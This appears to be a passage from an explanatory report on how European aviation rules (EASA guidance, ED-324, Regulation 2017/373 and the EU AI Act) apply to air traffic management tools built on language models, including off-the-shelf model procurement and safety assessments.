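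In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance, a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, AI that reasons from explicit knowledge, and Level 3 systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, reports that LLMs are now in scope and that EASA would consider off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality and with careful performance tests.

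The same post describes a new allowance under which EASA could lower the required assurance level by one, within firm limits, if the applicant can demonstrate that the AI makes operations safer overall. Issue 02 allows no such reduction. A provider might claim the allowance for a planning tool that prevents sector overloads, but it would need better evidence than a count of rerouted flights with no comparison group.

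Developers are also waiting for an agreed technical standard. The European standards body EUROCAE and the engineering organisation SAE International are jointly writing ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983. It covers the development and assurance of aviation systems that use machine learning, in the air and on the ground. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) hoped to publish the standard in June 2026.

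In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting information and worked examples should follow by the end of June 2027, when the committee also plans to have finished a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. The first edition may therefore leave important questions open for LLMs trained with reinforcement learning.

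### Buying a model without seeing its training data

Issue 02 has a section on off-the-shelf machine learning models. It was not written specifically for LLMs, but it gives an idea of what EASA might accept. A buyer can use the supplier's documentation to meet most of the objectives about training instead of repeating the developer's work. If the documentation is inadequate, those objectives apply in full.

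| Evidence | What the buyer can do | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | Define the task and its limits | The conditions for which the supplier designed the model |
| Test data | Collect and label its own cases | Enough information to avoid cases the model saw in training |
| Performance | Test the complete tool | A model that stays the same after the test |
| Training | Review the supplier's account | Nearly all the evidence |
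| Explanations for engineers | Change the input and observe the effect | Information about how the model works |
| Human oversight | Test its own staff with the tool | Warning of changes that could affect their work |

A buyer can estimate the error in use directly, even if it has never seen the training data and so cannot calculate the training error or the generalisation gap. For example, if it tests the summariser on 2,000 notices and finds serious omissions in 20 (1%), it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1.5%, provided the notices are independent and typical of future use.

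The test is valid only if the model wasn't trained on those notices. Old NOTAMs are widely available, and a supplier may have included them in the training data without keeping a usable list of them. The buyer can largely avoid this problem by testing on notices issued after the supplier froze the model. The test should also include enough rare and difficult notices, because 2,000 routine ones would show little about how the model handles airspace closures.

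Issue 02 covers models that developers freeze at approval and excludes those that keep learning in use, so the contract needs to fix the model's version, as it would under the FAA's process. An organisation that hosts an open model on its own computers has more control, but may know just as little about its training data.

EASA says a buyer that uses only some of a model's functions should deactivate the others. An LLM's ability to give route advice is hard to remove while keeping its ability to summarise. The buyer can instead restrict the tool built around the LLM, for example by making it accept only NOTAMs as input and output only certain fields. It is unclear whether EASA would accept this as deactivation.

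Fine-tuning would give the buyer more work. EASA treats further training of an existing model as transfer learning and applies all its learning-management objectives to the result. The buyer would have to document its own training data and process and still account for the original model. Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it probably fits the off-the-shelf approach better. The buyer would still need to test whether the search finds the right documents.

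EASA accepts that developers may be unable to open the "black box" completely. It allows additional safeguards to make up for some missing evidence on training and explanations, but not for a missing safety assessment. The independent count of arrivals could be one such safeguard for the planning assistant.

Another language model would be a weaker safeguard because it may miss the same reroutes. EASA asks applicants to check that errors are uncorrelated when a safety argument depends on independence. Using models from two suppliers would not establish this, because both may have been trained on much the same text.

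A bought-in LLM can meet many of EASA's requirements through tests of the complete tool, but evidence about its training is harder to provide. Fewer objectives may apply at low assurance levels, and Issue 03 may give more weight to performance tests. Until EASA settles those rules, a buyer with a closed model and a brief supplier document can't count on approval for a safety-related use.

### Two assessments under Regulation 2017/373

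The rules already in force apply to the whole service. Regulation 2017/373 defines a "functional system" as the procedures, people and equipment that work together to perform a function. A new planning assistant can change that system even if it is not connected to a controller's display. According to EASA, the authority approves the complete change, so approval of the software alone would not be enough.

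The type of assessment depends on the provider. Organisations that provide air traffic services, such as control centres, must carry out a safety assessment. They set safety criteria, analyse the risks of the change and compare them with the criteria, allowing for uncertainty. They also decide how to monitor the service after the change.

Other providers, such as those that supply navigation signals or surveillance data, must carry out a safety support assessment to show that the changed service will behave as specified, and only as specified, in a stated context. The specification can cover accuracy, availability and timeliness, among other properties. The organisation that uses the service is then better placed to judge how a failure could affect aircraft.

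Flow management is part of air traffic management but is not an air traffic service. EUROCONTROL, which manages traffic flows across Europe as the EU's Network Manager, would therefore normally carry out a safety support assessment for a flow-planning tool. A control centre introducing the same tool at its own flow management desk would need a safety assessment, because it would be changing the functional system of an air traffic service provider.

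Suppose the Network Manager specifies that its arrival forecasts must be within 5% of the actual number in 98% of busy hours. The tool forecasts 40 arrivals and 48 aircraft arrive, an error of about 17%. The safety support assessment would cover how often such errors occur. A safety assessment at the control centre would also cover whether the extra eight aircraft could overload a controller and what safeguards there would be.

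The tool could meet its specification by being wrong in only 1.5% of busy hours, but nearly all of those hours might fall on stormy afternoons, when controllers have the least capacity to spare. The control centre would need to know this before relying on the forecasts, and the 98% figure would not show it.

"Only as specified" is a hard standard for a language model to meet. A conventional program that forecasts arrivals can return a wrong number, but it won't invent a runway closure, as a chatbot asked for the same forecast might. A provider could reduce this problem with software that accepts only a number within a plausible range and discards any other text, though a wrong number could still get through.

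The supplier may also have duties, because EU rules adopted in 2023 cover the certification or declaration of air traffic equipment and the approval of organisations that design or produce it. In its plan for the AI rules, EASA lists those regulations and Regulation 2017/373 among the laws it expects to amend. A provider can assess an AI tool under the current change process, but should expect more specific evidence requirements later.

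### Whether planning counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a general law for all sectors. Its main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems and include rules on data, records, accuracy and human oversight. In the text adopted in 2024, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is a safety component of certain regulated products.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic but not air traffic. Its product list includes the EU law on civil aviation security, and the EU's basic aviation law only as it applies to unmanned aircraft and their equipment. On that wording, a tool that plans flows of airline traffic is not high-risk under either list. A tool that assigned work to individual controllers based on their behaviour might be, because the list of uses has a separate entry for managing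 workers.

Article 108 of the EU AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components, including those for air traffic management, must take account of the Act's high-risk requirements. Air traffic providers would meet those requirements through aviation rules. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to the requirements, meant to support AI in the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies.

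The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, so a provider should check the current text before classifying a tool. In its September 2026 paper, EASA still described Article 108 as the link between the Act and aviation law.

The classification of a planning tool then depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". The 2024 text defines this term to include a component whose failure endangers people's health or safety. The archive search assistant would usually fall outside that definition, since a wrong answer about an old program doesn't normally endanger anyone. The route adviser is harder to classify. To argue that it also falls outside, a provider would have to show that a bad suggestion could not overload a sector, or that other defences would reliably prevent danger if it did.
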